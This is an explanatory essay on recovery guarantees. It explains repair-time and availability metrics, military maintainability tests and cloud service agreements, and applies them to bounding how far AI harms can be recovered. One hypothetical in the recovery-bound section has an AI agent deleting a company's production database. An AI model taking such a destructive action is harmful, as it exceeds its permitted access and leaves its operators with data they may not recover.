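# Availability, repair-time and recovery-time targets as models for bounding how recoverable an AI system's harms are

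## What a recovery guarantee says

Reliability engineers have developed several kinds of numerical promise about how systems recover from failure. A cloud provider promises that its service will work for a stated share of the year, a defence contractor promises that most repairs will take less than a stated time, and a payment system's operator promises to resume service within hours of a disruption. Some AI safety researchers now want numerical guarantees too, mostly that an AI system will not cause harm in the first place. A recovery guarantee would instead set a minimum probability that, once an AI system has done harm, the world returns to an acceptable state within a given time. Whether the older promises can serve as a model depends on exactly what they promise, and the usual abbreviations leave much of that unclear.

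### One failure on a timeline

Take a company that keeps its invoices in a single database, and suppose that the database fails on a weekday morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Last good backup |
| 09:00 | The database fails |
| 09:30 | Staff notice |
| 10:15 | Engineers start the repair |
| 13:00 | The service is back |
| 17:00 | Staff have re-entered the lost invoices and cleared the backlog |

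Nothing entered between 02:00 and 09:00 is in the backup, so the database comes back seven hours out of date. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the target for how much recent data the company may lose, measured in time before the disruption. A seven-hour loss meets an RPO of 12 hours but misses an RPO of 4 hours. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the target for the longest time the service may stay down after a disruption, which in this case was four hours, from 09:00 to 13:00. Mean time to repair (MTTR), in its broad sense, covers the same four hours, but it averages them with the repair times of other failures and sets no limit on any one of them. None of these measures includes the afternoon, when the service works but the staff are still catching up.

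On January 31, 2017, the software-hosting company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its primary database. In its notice the next day, GitLab (2017) put the loss at six hours of data. The company's *Postmortem of GitLab Database Outage of January 31* later placed the missing changes between 17:20 and midnight UTC, a span of six hours and forty minutes, and estimated that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab never recovered those changes. It had the site back online at 18:14 UTC the next day, so the outage lasted a little over 18 hours, counted from midnight.

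### What the R stands for

Atlassian, which sells incident-management software, warns that the R in MTTR can stand for repair, recovery, respond or resolve, and that these are four different measurements. Standards bodies and armed forces have added more variants.

The narrowest reading counts only hands-on work. The US Department of Defense's vehicle specification *MIL-T-62531(AT)* defines MTTR as the time crews spend isolating a malfunction, repairing it and returning the vehicle to service, divided by the number of mission failures. Time spent waiting for spare parts does not count. This makes sense in a contract, because a manufacturer can design a part that comes out quickly but can't control the depot that sends the replacement. It can also produce odd results. In the department's electronic reliability handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, "system downtime" begins when somebody starts work on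 the malfunction, so a radar that stands broken all night until a technician arrives has no system downtime before morning. The handbook uses a separate term, mean downtime, for the average time a system is out of use, including delays.

Standards differ on whether to count the time it takes to detect a failure. The IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO technical report on safety systems, divides the time to restoration into four parts: detecting the failure, waiting before the repair starts, repairing, and making the component available for operation again. The Lexicon's *Mean Overall Repairing Time* covers all of these except detection. The mean time to restoration is therefore the mean detection time plus the mean overall repairing time, or half an hour plus three and a half hours for the invoice database. According to the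 Lexicon's *Mean Time to Repair*, ISO 14224 leaves out detection time because it deals only with detected faults, and there is no data on how long they went unnoticed.

The International Electrotechnical Commission has tried to settle the terminology in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, whose entry *mean time to restoration* (2015) keeps the abbreviation MTTR but deprecates both "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery". Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) measures from the instant of failure, or from detection if that instant can't be determined. The storage industry still uses the deprecated name for much the same interval. SNIA's *mean time to repair* runs from the failure to complete functionality and includes the time to notice the failure. Measuring from detection is reasonable for bookkeeping, but it understates how long hidden faults last. If a fault corrupts records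 for an unknown number of weeks and then takes an hour to fix once detected, it counts as one hour in the average.

| Reading of MTTR | Clock starts | Clock stops | Invoice database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active repair | Work begins, 10:15 | Service restored, 13:00 | 2 h 45 min |
| Overall repair | Detection, 09:30 | Service restored, 13:00 | 3 h 30 min |
| Restoration or recovery of service | Failure, 09:00 | Service restored, 13:00 | 4 h |
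| Resolution, backlog included | Failure, 09:00 | Backlog cleared, 17:00 | 8 h |

### Availability

Availability is the long-run fraction of time that a system is working. If the mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average working time from one failure to the next, then

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

The National Academies define availability as mean time between failures (MTBF) divided by the sum of MTBF and mean time to repair (MTTR). With an MTBF of 1,000 hours and an MTTR of 4 hours, availability is 1,000/1,004, or 99.6%, which is about 35 hours of downtime a year. If the owner counts only the 2 hours and 45 minutes of active repair, the same equipment reaches 99.7% and appears to be down for 24 hours a year. *Availability*, a short NASA guide (Adams, 2016), distinguishes three measures by what they count as downtime. Inherent availability counts only corrective repairs,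 achieved availability adds scheduled maintenance, and operational availability also adds logistics and administrative delays. Operational availability is what a user experiences, but Adams notes that it is the hardest to determine, partly because it depends on resources outside the design organisation.

Service operators usually start from an availability percentage and calculate the downtime it allows. Google's *Availability Table* shows that a target of 99% allows 3.65 days of downtime a year, 99.9% allows 8.76 hours, and 99.999% allows 5.26 minutes. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company mostly avoids measuring its own services this way, because a time-based measure means little for a service spread across the globe.

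Even a demanding availability target does not fix the length of a single outage. A service at 99.9% may fail once a year for 8.76 hours or 526 times for a minute each, and over ten years it could use its whole allowance in one outage of about three and a half days. The formula also assumes that every failure ends. If one failure in a thousand puts the system into an unrecoverable state, from which it cannot return to acceptable operation, the true mean time to repair is infinite and the long-run availability is zero, however fast the other 999 repairs are. An operator who averages only the completed repairs will not see this problem until such a failure happens.

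### Averages, targets and guarantees

A measured average describes past repairs, and very different repair times can produce the same average. Ten repairs average four hours if each takes four hours, or if nine take one hour and the tenth takes 31. Even if the operator knew that the true mean was four hours, that alone would establish only that at most one repair in ten takes 40 hours or longer, by Markov's inequality. A tighter limit requires knowing how repair times are distributed, which US military testers set out to learn.

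A target, such as a recovery time objective (RTO) of four hours, records what an organisation has decided it wants, and has perhaps paid for, without giving the probability of achieving it. A guarantee is a claim about what will happen, supported by evidence. The US Department of Defense reflects part of this distinction in its terms, using "predicted" for what engineers expect from analysis and past experience and "demonstrated" for what they have measured under conditions fixed in advance. Its handbook requires representative test results, rather than a prediction, as proof that equipment meets a reliability requirement.

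### Where recovery targets come from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the usual way to derive an RTO and an RPO in SP 800-34, its 2010 guide to contingency planning for federal information systems. Planners carry out a business impact analysis. They first list the processes that depend on the system and establish with managers what an outage would do to each. Next they identify the staff, buildings, equipment, software, data files and vital records needed to resume those processes. They then use these findings to rank the system's components in the order in which to restore them.

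An organisation sets a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) for each process based on the impact of an outage. The MTD is the longest outage the process's owner is willing to accept. In NIST's illustrative figures, an organisation can go 72 hours without invoice processing, even though the outage would affect more than 1,000 staff, but only 30 hours without preparing a report whose absence would attract media coverage. Mission-essential federal functions have an MTD of 12 hours or less.

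The MTD applies to a business process, while the RTO applies to the systems that support it. The RTO must normally be shorter, because someone still has to work through the backlog from the outage. NIST's sample analysis for paying vendors has an MTD of 72 hours and an RTO of 48 hours, which leaves 24 hours to catch up. On the timeline above, the company would compare its MTD with the full eight hours to 17:00. The RPO, which is 12 hours in NIST's example, is not part of this calculation. It depends on how much lost data the process can tolerate, and it limits the time between backups.

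Cost comes into it too. The longer a disruption lasts the more it costs, and the shorter the RTO the more the organisation must spend on recovery: a mirrored system that takes over at once is expensive, a tape backup cheap. NIST advises planners to plot the two curves and look for the point where they cross. (Strictly, the total is lowest where the curves' slopes cancel out, which need not be at the crossing.)

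GitLab's incident would have met NIST's sample targets for vendor payments. The outage lasted about 18 hours against an RTO of 48 hours, and GitLab lost under seven hours of data against an RPO of 12 hours. GitLab still called losing production data unacceptable. Different businesses tolerate different losses, but the comparison also shows that an RPO is an allowance, agreed in advance, for data that may never be recovered.

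An RTO does not guarantee that recovery will be on time. When an organisation cannot yet meet its RTO and cannot extend its MTD, NIST tells it to write a plan of action with milestones. Evidence that a system can recover in time comes from exercises, and NIST's sample schedule for a high-impact system has one failover test a year, in which the system moves to its alternate site. Such tests find broken procedures, but they are a slow way to establish a probability. To show with 95% confidence that recovery succeeds at least 95% of the time, an organisation would need 59 independent tests without a failure.

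### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers have proposed guarantees that go well beyond a rehearsed target. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens orders for DNA synthesis. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences useful for making pathogens or toxins, and the system must verify that the risk from each sequence stays below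 a conservative bound.

The guarantee may be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. Where neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. They ask for these guarantees because they do not think testing is enough. A car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay as they were in the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the estimated failure rate would then no longer hold.

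The weak point is the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. That is a fair answer, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The bound is also lower for claims about recovery than for claims about a single action, because the model has to stay right through the whole aftermath.

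### A bound on recovery

Let D be a stated kind of harmful event. Let T be the time from D until the world is back in a set of states that people have agreed to regard as acceptable, with T infinite if it never gets back. A recovery bound is the claim that

P(T ≤ t given D) ≥ p.

If D is the deletion of a company's production database by an AI agent, t is 24 hours and p is 0.95, the claim is that at least 95% of such deletions end in full recovery within a day. Engineers have long used this form. The US Department of Defense defines "repairability" as the probability that a failed item is working again within a specified time of active repair, and Adams defines maintainability in nearly the same words. For AI, what has to recover may be much larger than an item of equipment. Unlike a mean recovery time, the bound still makes sense when some events are beyond repair, because they count toward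 the 5% allowed to miss the deadline.

Dalrymple and colleagues state their guarantees as limits on harm. Their specifications may use probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for how likely something is to happen by a given time, so a recovery bound would fit into the framework. They also give a reason to want one when they recommend monitoring a running AI system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, for example. They call this defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.

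The two bounds multiply, so if D has a probability of at most h in a year, the probability that D happens and the world is not back within t is at most h(1 − p). With h at 1% and p at 95%, that is one in 2,000. But p has to hold in the cases where D has occurred, which is where a recovery bound for AI is most open to doubt. If developers have proved that D is next to impossible and it happens anyway, a likely explanation is that their world model was wrong. A recovery bound proved in the same model then loses its support just when people need it. Evidence from another source, such as deliberate failures and real restorations, would be less exposed to the same mistake.

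A recovery bound cannot replace a bound on harm. It permits any number of harmful events as long as enough of them end in time, and it does not measure what people suffer in the meantime. NIST prefers prevention to recovery wherever prevention is feasible and cost-effective, and there is no obvious reason to rank them differently for AI.

Promises about a radar set, a payment system and an AI agent become comparable once their makers have answered four questions:

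1. What is promised? It may be that the service runs again, that the data is back, or that people are no worse off than before.
2. Given which event? NIST's sample analysis gives a web server 24 hours after a "worst case" disruption that requires a complete rebuild. Many targets name no event at all.
3. On which clock? It can start at the failure, at its detection or at the first hour of work, and it can stop before or after the backlog is gone.
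4. With what proof? The answer may be a record of past repairs, a test under agreed conditions, a yearly exercise, a mathematical proof relative to a model, or nothing beyond the promise itself.

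## The US military's test of repair times

A buyer who knows only the average repair time can't tell how long the slowest repairs will take, or whether the average is accurate. The US Department of Defense's standard for testing repair times, *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), better known as MIL-STD-471A, set out how a contractor had to show that service technicians could repair a new radar or aircraft within the times in its contract. The department revised the standard in 1975, and the Air Force added a supplement on built-in test equipment in 1978.

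The standard has three phases. In verification, the contractor checks its predicted repair times while the design is still changing. In demonstration, the contractor and customer jointly test whether the equipment meets the contract. In evaluation, the customer assesses how the equipment performs with real crews, bases and supplies.

MIL-STD-471A is no longer in force. Commerce Business Daily's *New "Dual-Use" Handbook on Maintainability* (1995) announced that, following a 1994 memo from the Secretary of Defense, a standards council had decided to cancel it, reissue it unchanged as a handbook, and then merge it into a single new handbook. That handbook, MIL-HDBK-470A, appeared in August 1997. Document Center's *MIL-HDBK-470 Designing and Developing Maintainable Products and Systems, Volume I*, a standards vendor's catalogue entry, lists it as current and last validated in August 2024. The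 handbook offers guidance only, and GlobalSpec reproduces a warning that nobody may cite its appendix as a requirement, so a customer who wants the test has to write it into the contract. A British manual, the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, reprints all eleven test methods from MIL-HDBK-470A, and the US Navy's operational testers still give maintenance demonstrations their own section in OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022).

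### The shape of repair times

Several of the tests assume that repair times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Under this assumption, most repairs are relatively short and a few take much longer. The Department of Defense justifies the assumption on the grounds that it fits extensive field data well.

The way technicians work helps to explain why a lognormal distribution fits repair times. RCA Service Company's *Maintainability Engineering* (1963), an Air Force study, collected field data because so little existed on how long repairs took. It divided a repair into five steps: noticing a problem, tracing it to one piece of equipment, diagnosing the defective part, repairing or replacing it, and checking the result. In 101 measured tasks, finding the fault took more of the productive time than anything else. A technician who guesses wrong has to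 retrace the steps and diagnose again. An obscure fault, an awkward cabinet and an inexperienced technician also tend to multiply the repair time rather than each add a fixed number of minutes. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent influences is roughly normal, so the logarithm of repair time should be roughly normal too. This explanation is idealised, and the field data are stronger evidence for the model.

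The US Department of Defense works through an example in its reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-338B, using 46 active repair times from a ground electronic system. The shortest repair took 12 minutes and the longest 24.5 hours. The natural logarithms of the times have a mean of 0.659 and a standard deviation of 1.114, from which

median = e^0.659 = 1.93 hours

mean = e^(0.659 + 1.114²/2) = 3.60 hours

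95th percentile = e^(0.659 + 1.645 × 1.114) = 12.08 hours.

Half the repairs take under two hours, but one in twenty takes more than twelve, over three times the mean. The mean describes neither the short repairs nor the long ones well. About 71% of repairs finish sooner than the mean, and the two longest account for 28% of all the hours worked. Software engineers have had the same problem with MTTR.

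The bound on repair time depends heavily on the lognormal assumption. From a mean of 3.60 hours alone, Markov's inequality shows only that at least 95% of repairs finish within 72 hours. The lognormal model lowers that limit to 12 hours, but only two of the 46 repairs took longer than 12 hours, so the data provide little evidence about the shape of the distribution beyond that point.

A distribution with the same mean but a different shape would have a different tail. The handbook uses the normal distribution for simple swaps that take a consistent time. In its example, the mean is 29 minutes and 90% of repairs finish within 44. It uses an exponential distribution for a large computer that was down 15 times in a month, for 80 minutes on average. The computer company's warranty contract penalized any downtime over 100 minutes. Although the mean is below that limit, the model gives only a 71%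 chance that a given outage will meet it, and the 95th percentile is 240 minutes.

Like the availability formula, all three distributions assume that every repair eventually ends. This assumption causes few problems for a radar, because the owner can replace a unit that is beyond repair.

### Staging the failures

The standard gives preference to failures that occur naturally. But good equipment doesn't fail often enough to provide enough cases for a test, so the testers may cause failures on purpose, which is now widely known as fault injection. They fit faulty parts, misalign components, disconnect leads or short-circuit them. A contractor could easily pass such a test by picking faults that are simple to repair or by coaching the technicians, and most of the rules exist to prevent that.

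The first set of rules determines which faults the test includes. The contractor lists every module in the equipment, the repair it would need, the estimated repair time and the expected failure rate, adjusted for the number of such modules and how much of the time they run. It then groups repairs that involve similar work and take similar times. Each group's share of the test equals its share of expected failures. In the standard's example, a radar test with 50 repairs, the contractor draws up a pool of 200 candidates. A group responsible for 17.7% of expected failures supplies 35 candidates and nine of the repairs in the test, while a group responsible for 1.6% supplies three candidates and one repair. The test team selects repairs from the pool at random and makes the final choice only just before the demonstration. If a part can fail in several ways, one is chosen at random, weighted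 by how often each occurs.

Under this procedure, the promise applies to the mix of failures that engineers expect in service, so a common fault counts for more than a rare one. If the expected failure rates are wrong, the sample is wrong too. A fault that makes up one failure in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 repairs. The standard also forbids testers to insert a faulty part where normal procedures could then cause extensive damage to the equipment. This rule is sensible, but it excludes some of the failures that would be hardest to recover from.

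The rules also require testers to hide the fault's cause from the technician. The testers check that the equipment works, then insert the fault while the technician is elsewhere. They must use a defective part that looks as if it failed naturally, install it the way the original was installed, and leave no clue in the work area that a real failure would not have left. They also keep the spare parts and manuals for the job out of sight, since a replacement amplifier on the bench would reveal which part had failed. The technician starts with the symptoms and whatever fault report a crew would normally have filed.

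Without these precautions the test would skip the slowest productive part of the job. Pliska, Jew and Angus (1978), in *Maintainability Prediction and Analysis Study*, criticised several methods of predicting repair times for a similar omission, because they started from a known failed part, whereas real maintenance starts from a symptom. Blinding doesn't control for how testers induce the failure. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems notes that they can often induce the same failure in different ways, some with symptoms that are easier to detect, and that the choice may change the repair time.

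Military or civil service technicians with the training and skill level planned for the job must do the repairs, unless the contractor's staff would do them in service. They use the spares, test equipment, workspace and manuals that a real unit would have. If a technician finds the manual inadequate and the test team agrees, the team stops that repair and discards the time. The contractor then corrects the manual, and the technician repeats the task.

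### Whose time counts

A stopwatch records the whole repair, but only "chargeable" time counts against the contractor. All direct maintenance downtime is chargeable unless the rules or the test team exclude it. The team includes both the customer and the contractor, and a test director named by the customer settles deadlocks.

The test excludes repair time that the contractor isn't responsible for. If a technician swaps two connectors because they look alike and the manual gives no warning, the time counts, because the design contributed to the mistake. Time lost to a mistake unrelated to the design, the manuals or the contractor's training doesn't count. If the inserted fault damages another part, the time for both repairs counts, unless the damage came from the way the testers staged the fault. Time spent fetching tools and spares counts only if the equipment's design affects how long it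 takes. The test also excludes accident damage, and supply and administrative delays clearly outside the contractor's control. For aircraft, it excludes battle damage as well.

The team also deletes the time saved by correcting a misleading procedure, once the contractor has made the correction and the team has verified it. This rewards improvement, but the final score then reflects somewhat better equipment than the technicians repaired.

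The standard's aircraft example shows that leaving out supply delays changes the promise most. The customer wants each aircraft to be available 75% of the time. An aircraft that flies two hours a day in four-hour flights makes one flight every 48 hours, so it may be down for 12 hours per flight. The standard subtracts 0.2 hours for non-chargeable maintenance and one hour for supply and administrative delays, so the contractor must keep chargeable downtime to 10.8 hours per flight.

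If spares run short and delays average five hours instead of one, the contractor still meets its repair time of 10.8 hours, but the aircraft is down for 16 hours in every 48 and its availability falls to 67%. The one-hour delay was an assumption in the paperwork, and the contractor's repair test could not have shown it to be wrong. The evaluation phase might, but by then the figure is no longer part of what the contractor has promised. This division of responsibility is fair between buyer and seller, but it means that no tested promise covers a pilot's whole wait for an aircraft.

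### How many repairs are enough

A test based on a sample of repairs can be wrong in two ways. The producer's risk is the probability that it rejects equipment whose true performance meets the target. The consumer's risk is the probability that it accepts equipment whose true performance is at the worst tolerable level. Calculating these risks requires a contract that specifies both the target and the worst tolerable value. The number of repairs the test needs depends heavily on how far apart those values are.

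In the standard's first example the target is a mean of 30 minutes, the worst tolerable mean is 45 minutes, and both risks are 0.05. The variance of the logarithms of the repair times, v, is 0.6. The number of repairs is

n = (z₁ × 30 + z₂ × 45)² × (e^v − 1) / (45 − 30)²,

where z₁ and z₂ are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities equal to the producer's and consumer's risks. Both are 1.65 here, and n comes to 56. The equipment passes if the 56 repairs average no more than about 36 minutes. Equipment with a true mean of 30 minutes then passes 95% of the time and equipment with a true mean of 45 passes 5% of the time. In between, luck has a large say: with a true mean of 40 minutes, the chance of passing is 21%.

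The second example concerns the tail. The target is a 95th percentile of 1.5 hours, the worst tolerable value is 2 hours, both risks are 0.10 and v is 1.0. The formula becomes

n = v × (1 + 1.65²/2) × ((z₁ + z₂) / ln(2/1.5))²,

with z₁ and z₂ now 1.28, and gives 187 repairs. This is the closest that the standard comes to a recovery bound. If the equipment passes, the customer has evidence that, given a failure from the agreed mix, technicians complete at least 95% of repairs within two chargeable hours.

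With both risks at 0.05, v at 0.6 and a worst tolerable value one and a half times the target, as in the first example, the percentile test would need 94 repairs and the test of the mean 56. The difference is more than threefold in the published examples because they use different assumptions. The percentile example tolerates twice the risk, which reduces the number of repairs needed. It also assumes more variable repair times and has to separate two values that are closer together in proportion, both of which increase the number.

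Both formulas need v before the test begins. The Department of Defense allows planners to take it from similar equipment or, failing that, from a prediction, and tells them to use a cautious upper estimate. Observed averages of v ranged from 0.5 to 1.3. Across that range, the number of repairs needed in the first example rises from 45 to 182. The 46 repairs in the reliability handbook have a v of 1.24, near the top of the observed range. Pliska and colleagues found existing methods of predicting repair times relatively ineffective for the electronics of the late 1970s.

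A consumer's risk of 0.10 means that a bad system has at most a 10% chance of being accepted. The share of accepted systems that are bad also depends on how many bad systems contractors submit. The standard does not set one level of risk for everyone, and the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems observes that customers often leave the contractor to propose a test plan. A wrongful rejection brings redesign, delay and financial loss for the contractor, while a wrongful acceptance leaves the customer with higher support costs for as long as the equipment is in service. The manual regards wrongful acceptance as the worse error in most engineering situations. For a fixed number of repairs, reducing one risk raises the other, so the customer can have more protection only if somebody pays for more test repairs or the contractor accepts a higher risk of wrongful rejection.

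### When the lognormal fails

The Department of Defense warns that repair times may not follow a lognormal distribution for equipment with a high degree of built-in diagnostics, and recommends a distribution-free test wherever testers suspect this. The British manual extends the warning to equipment with a large amount of electronics, and advises testers to check the fit statistically first. The likely reason is that built-in diagnostics create two kinds of repair. A technician can swap a faulty module in minutes if the equipment identifies it, but may need hours to find the fault manually if it doesn't. A single curve fitted to both kinds can give badly wrong estimates for the slow repairs.

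The 1978 supplement deals with built-in diagnosis directly. For each simulated fault, testers record whether the equipment reports it at once, shows something odd, or gives no sign of it. They also count false alarms and the number of modules that could still contain the fault. In one illustration, the built-in test narrows a fault to four modules, an external tester narrows it to two, and a technician finds the faulty one by hand. These records include undetected faults, which repair times leave out because nobody has started repairing them.

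The distribution-free tests count only how many repairs exceed a time limit. In the standard's example, the limit is 30 minutes. Equipment is considered good if half of its repairs take longer than that and unacceptable if three-quarters do. The risks of rejecting good equipment and accepting unacceptable equipment are both set at 0.10. The test uses 23 repairs, and the equipment passes if at most 14 exceed the limit.

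| Requirement | Each risk | Assumed distribution | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 30 minutes, at worst 45 | 0.05 | Lognormal, v = 0.6 | 56 |
| 95th percentile of 1.5 hours, at worst 2 | 0.10 | Lognormal, v = 1.0 | 187 |
| Half of repairs over 30 minutes, at worst three-quarters | 0.10 | None | 23 |

The last test concerns only the middle of the distribution, so equipment could pass however long its slowest repairs took. For a limit on the 95th percentile, the standard offers another distribution-free test, which gives the customer 90% confidence if none of 50 repairs exceeds the limit. The same reasoning applies to the 59 faultless recovery tests in the previous section and to drills for AI systems. The customer no longer has to trust the lognormal model, but the contractor needs better equipment than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. Equipment whose 95th percentile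 exactly equals the limit would pass only about 8% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the contractor would need equipment that exceeds the limit in only about one repair in 500.

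## Cloud availability targets and the dispute over mean time to repair

The military tests limit how long a repair may take. Cloud providers' standard contracts usually promise instead that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time, without limiting the length of any single outage. To measure how fast they recover, many operators calculate mean time to repair (MTTR), an average that some of their own engineers consider useless.

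### How a cloud service states its target

A service level indicator is the quantity an operator measures, such as the share of requests that succeed or the share of minutes in which users can reach their mail. A service level objective is a target for that indicator over a stated period (the measurement window), such as 99.9% over a calendar month. A service level agreement is a contract that gives the customer something, usually money, if the service falls short. Operators often set their internal objective above the contractual level so that engineers have some warning before the company owes a refund.

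The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits. At 99.9% it is 0.1% of the window, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. Google uses the budget to settle disputes between developers, who want to release changes quickly, and operations staff, who know that changes cause outages. Releases go ahead until the budget runs out.

A yearly availability figure measures only total downtime, so a 99.9% target allows either one outage of 8.76 hours or about 526 outages of one minute. A shop that takes orders by email could ignore the one-minute outages but would lose a working day to the long one.

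A shorter window, such as a month, separates the two cases. The long outage reduces availability in its month to 98.8%, while the one-minute outages, spread evenly, leave every month at about 99.9%. The monthly window makes a long outage score worse but doesn't limit how long it can last.

### What Microsoft promises for Exchange Online

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. In the December 2025 edition of its agreement for online services, Microsoft (2025) defines downtime for Exchange Online as any period when users can't send or receive email with Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser. If the desktop program or the phone app fails while the browser version works, that isn't downtime. The formula is

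uptime percentage = (user minutes − downtime) / user minutes × 100.

User minutes are the minutes in the calendar month multiplied by the number of users. Downtime is each incident's length in minutes multiplied by the number of users affected. According to Microsoft's *Explain service level agreement (SLAs) concepts*, the percentage applies to one customer organisation's account. Weighting by users is reasonable, but it can hide a long outage in part of a company. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have no email for seven hours, uptime for a 30-day month is still 99.903%, so Microsoft owes nothing.

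| Uptime in the month | Credit, as a share of the month's fee | Outage for all users that triggers it (30-day month) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 99.9% | 25% | Over 43.2 minutes |
| Below 99% | 50% | Over 7.2 hours |
| Below 95% | 100% | Over 36 hours |

After 36 hours the credit stops growing, so the agreement gives Microsoft no further financial reason to hurry.

Microsoft excludes failures caused by denial-of-service attacks, faults in other companies' networks, the customer's misconfiguration, and factors outside its reasonable control, such as natural disasters and war. It doesn't count slow performance as downtime either. These exclusions may divide responsibility fairly, but users still wait just as long, as with the late spares in the military test.

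Microsoft measures email delivery time separately, using the fastest 95% of messages in the month. A day-long outage takes up about 3.3% of a 30-day month, so if mail flows evenly, all the messages it delays could fall within the slowest 5%, which the measure ignores.

To receive a credit, customers must file a claim by the end of the following month. The claim must give the time and duration of the downtime, the number and location of affected users, and the errors. The credit is their only remedy under the agreement, and it does not cover lost revenue. It is a form of compensation, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, and for most businesses it would offset only a small part of the loss.

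### The outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most Exchange Online users lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the outage to a Windows defect that had gone unnoticed for months in the configuration of Exchange Online's network gateway servers. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would not have disrupted the service without the defect.

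As servers dropped out, the system automatically moved their traffic to healthy servers around the world, which spread the failure and sped it up. Redundancy works best when failures are independent. If two independent sites are each available 99% of the time and either can carry the full load, the service is available 99.99% of the time. Sites that share a defect and pass their load to each other can fail together.

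Recovery was slow partly because engineers first had to find the defect. They then had to restart each affected server twice across a large fleet, once before applying the fix and once to activate it.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business email. It had extended the period for retrying delivery to 48 hours, and the queued business messages eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices. A customer with a recovery point objective (RPO) and a recovery time objective (RTO) of four hours each would have met the RPO but badly missed the RTO.

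The reported length of the outage depends on which start and end times are used. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported that his organisation was without email for nearly 18 hours, while Microsoft's preliminary report gave 23 hours and 50 minutes. Office Watch's *30 hour Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) counted 30 hours and 5 minutes, which matches a start time of 10:05 GMT that Redmond saw in Microsoft's records and took for an error. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, Microsoft declared the incident resolved only at 04:15 UTC on November 14, after more monitoring and clearing the email backlog.

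| Clock | Duration | Month's uptime if all users were down throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Redmond's organisation | Nearly 18 h | 97.5% |
| Microsoft's period of impact | 23 h 50 min | 96.7% |
| Office Watch's early count | 30 h 5 min | 95.8% |
| Start of impact to declared resolution | 35 h 55 min | 95.01% |

Under the December 2025 terms, all four durations would earn a 50% credit. The longest is five minutes short of 36 hours, beyond which Microsoft would refund the whole month. Actual claims would vary because some users had partial or intermittent access.

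Based on the length Microsoft reported, the outage used 33 times the monthly error budget for a customer whose users were all down throughout. The 99.9% target entitled that customer to a refund if the service fell short, but did not guarantee that email would be restored within any set time.

### Can MTTR show an improvement?

Averaging recovery times is a poor way to fill that gap, because an average hides long outages and can misrepresent how a team is doing. If a provider has 99 incidents of half an hour each and then one that lasts 23 hours and 50 minutes, its MTTR rises from 30 minutes to 44. A manager might conclude that the team had become much slower, although 99 of the 100 incidents took the usual half hour.

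In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Google engineer Davidovič (2021) used incident data from three companies to test whether MTTR can at least show that a team has improved. According to *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022), the datasets contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, of which 173, 103 and 609 were from 2019.

Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a random experiment many times and records how often each result occurs. Nash repeated the test on other companies' data, as she describes in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. One group of incidents keeps its original durations, while every incident in the other group is made 10% shorter, as if the company had bought a tool that always worked. The computer averages random samples from each group and subtracts one average from the other. If MTTR were a reliable measure, the differences would cluster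 around 10%.

For most of Nash's companies, the results were widely scattered. In many runs MTTR got worse, even though the imaginary tool had shortened every incident, and in many others it exaggerated the improvement. Only one company, which had thousands of incidents, produced results close to a narrow curve around 10%, and even its MTTR sometimes got worse. Davidovič also simulated companies where nothing had changed and found that MTTR could still appear to rise or fall sharply.

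A rough calculation shows why. Let n be the number of incidents before the improvement and again after it, and let c be the standard deviation of their durations divided by the mean. After a real improvement of 10%, the chance that MTTR fails to go down is about

Φ(−0.1 × √n / (c × √1.81)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and 1.81 is 1 + 0.9². The lognormal model fitted to the 46 military repair times in the previous section gives c = 1.57. With 100 incidents before and 100 after, MTTR would fail to show the improvement 32% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 1,200 incidents in each period. As Nash points out, a company can get more data for its MTTR only by having more incidents.

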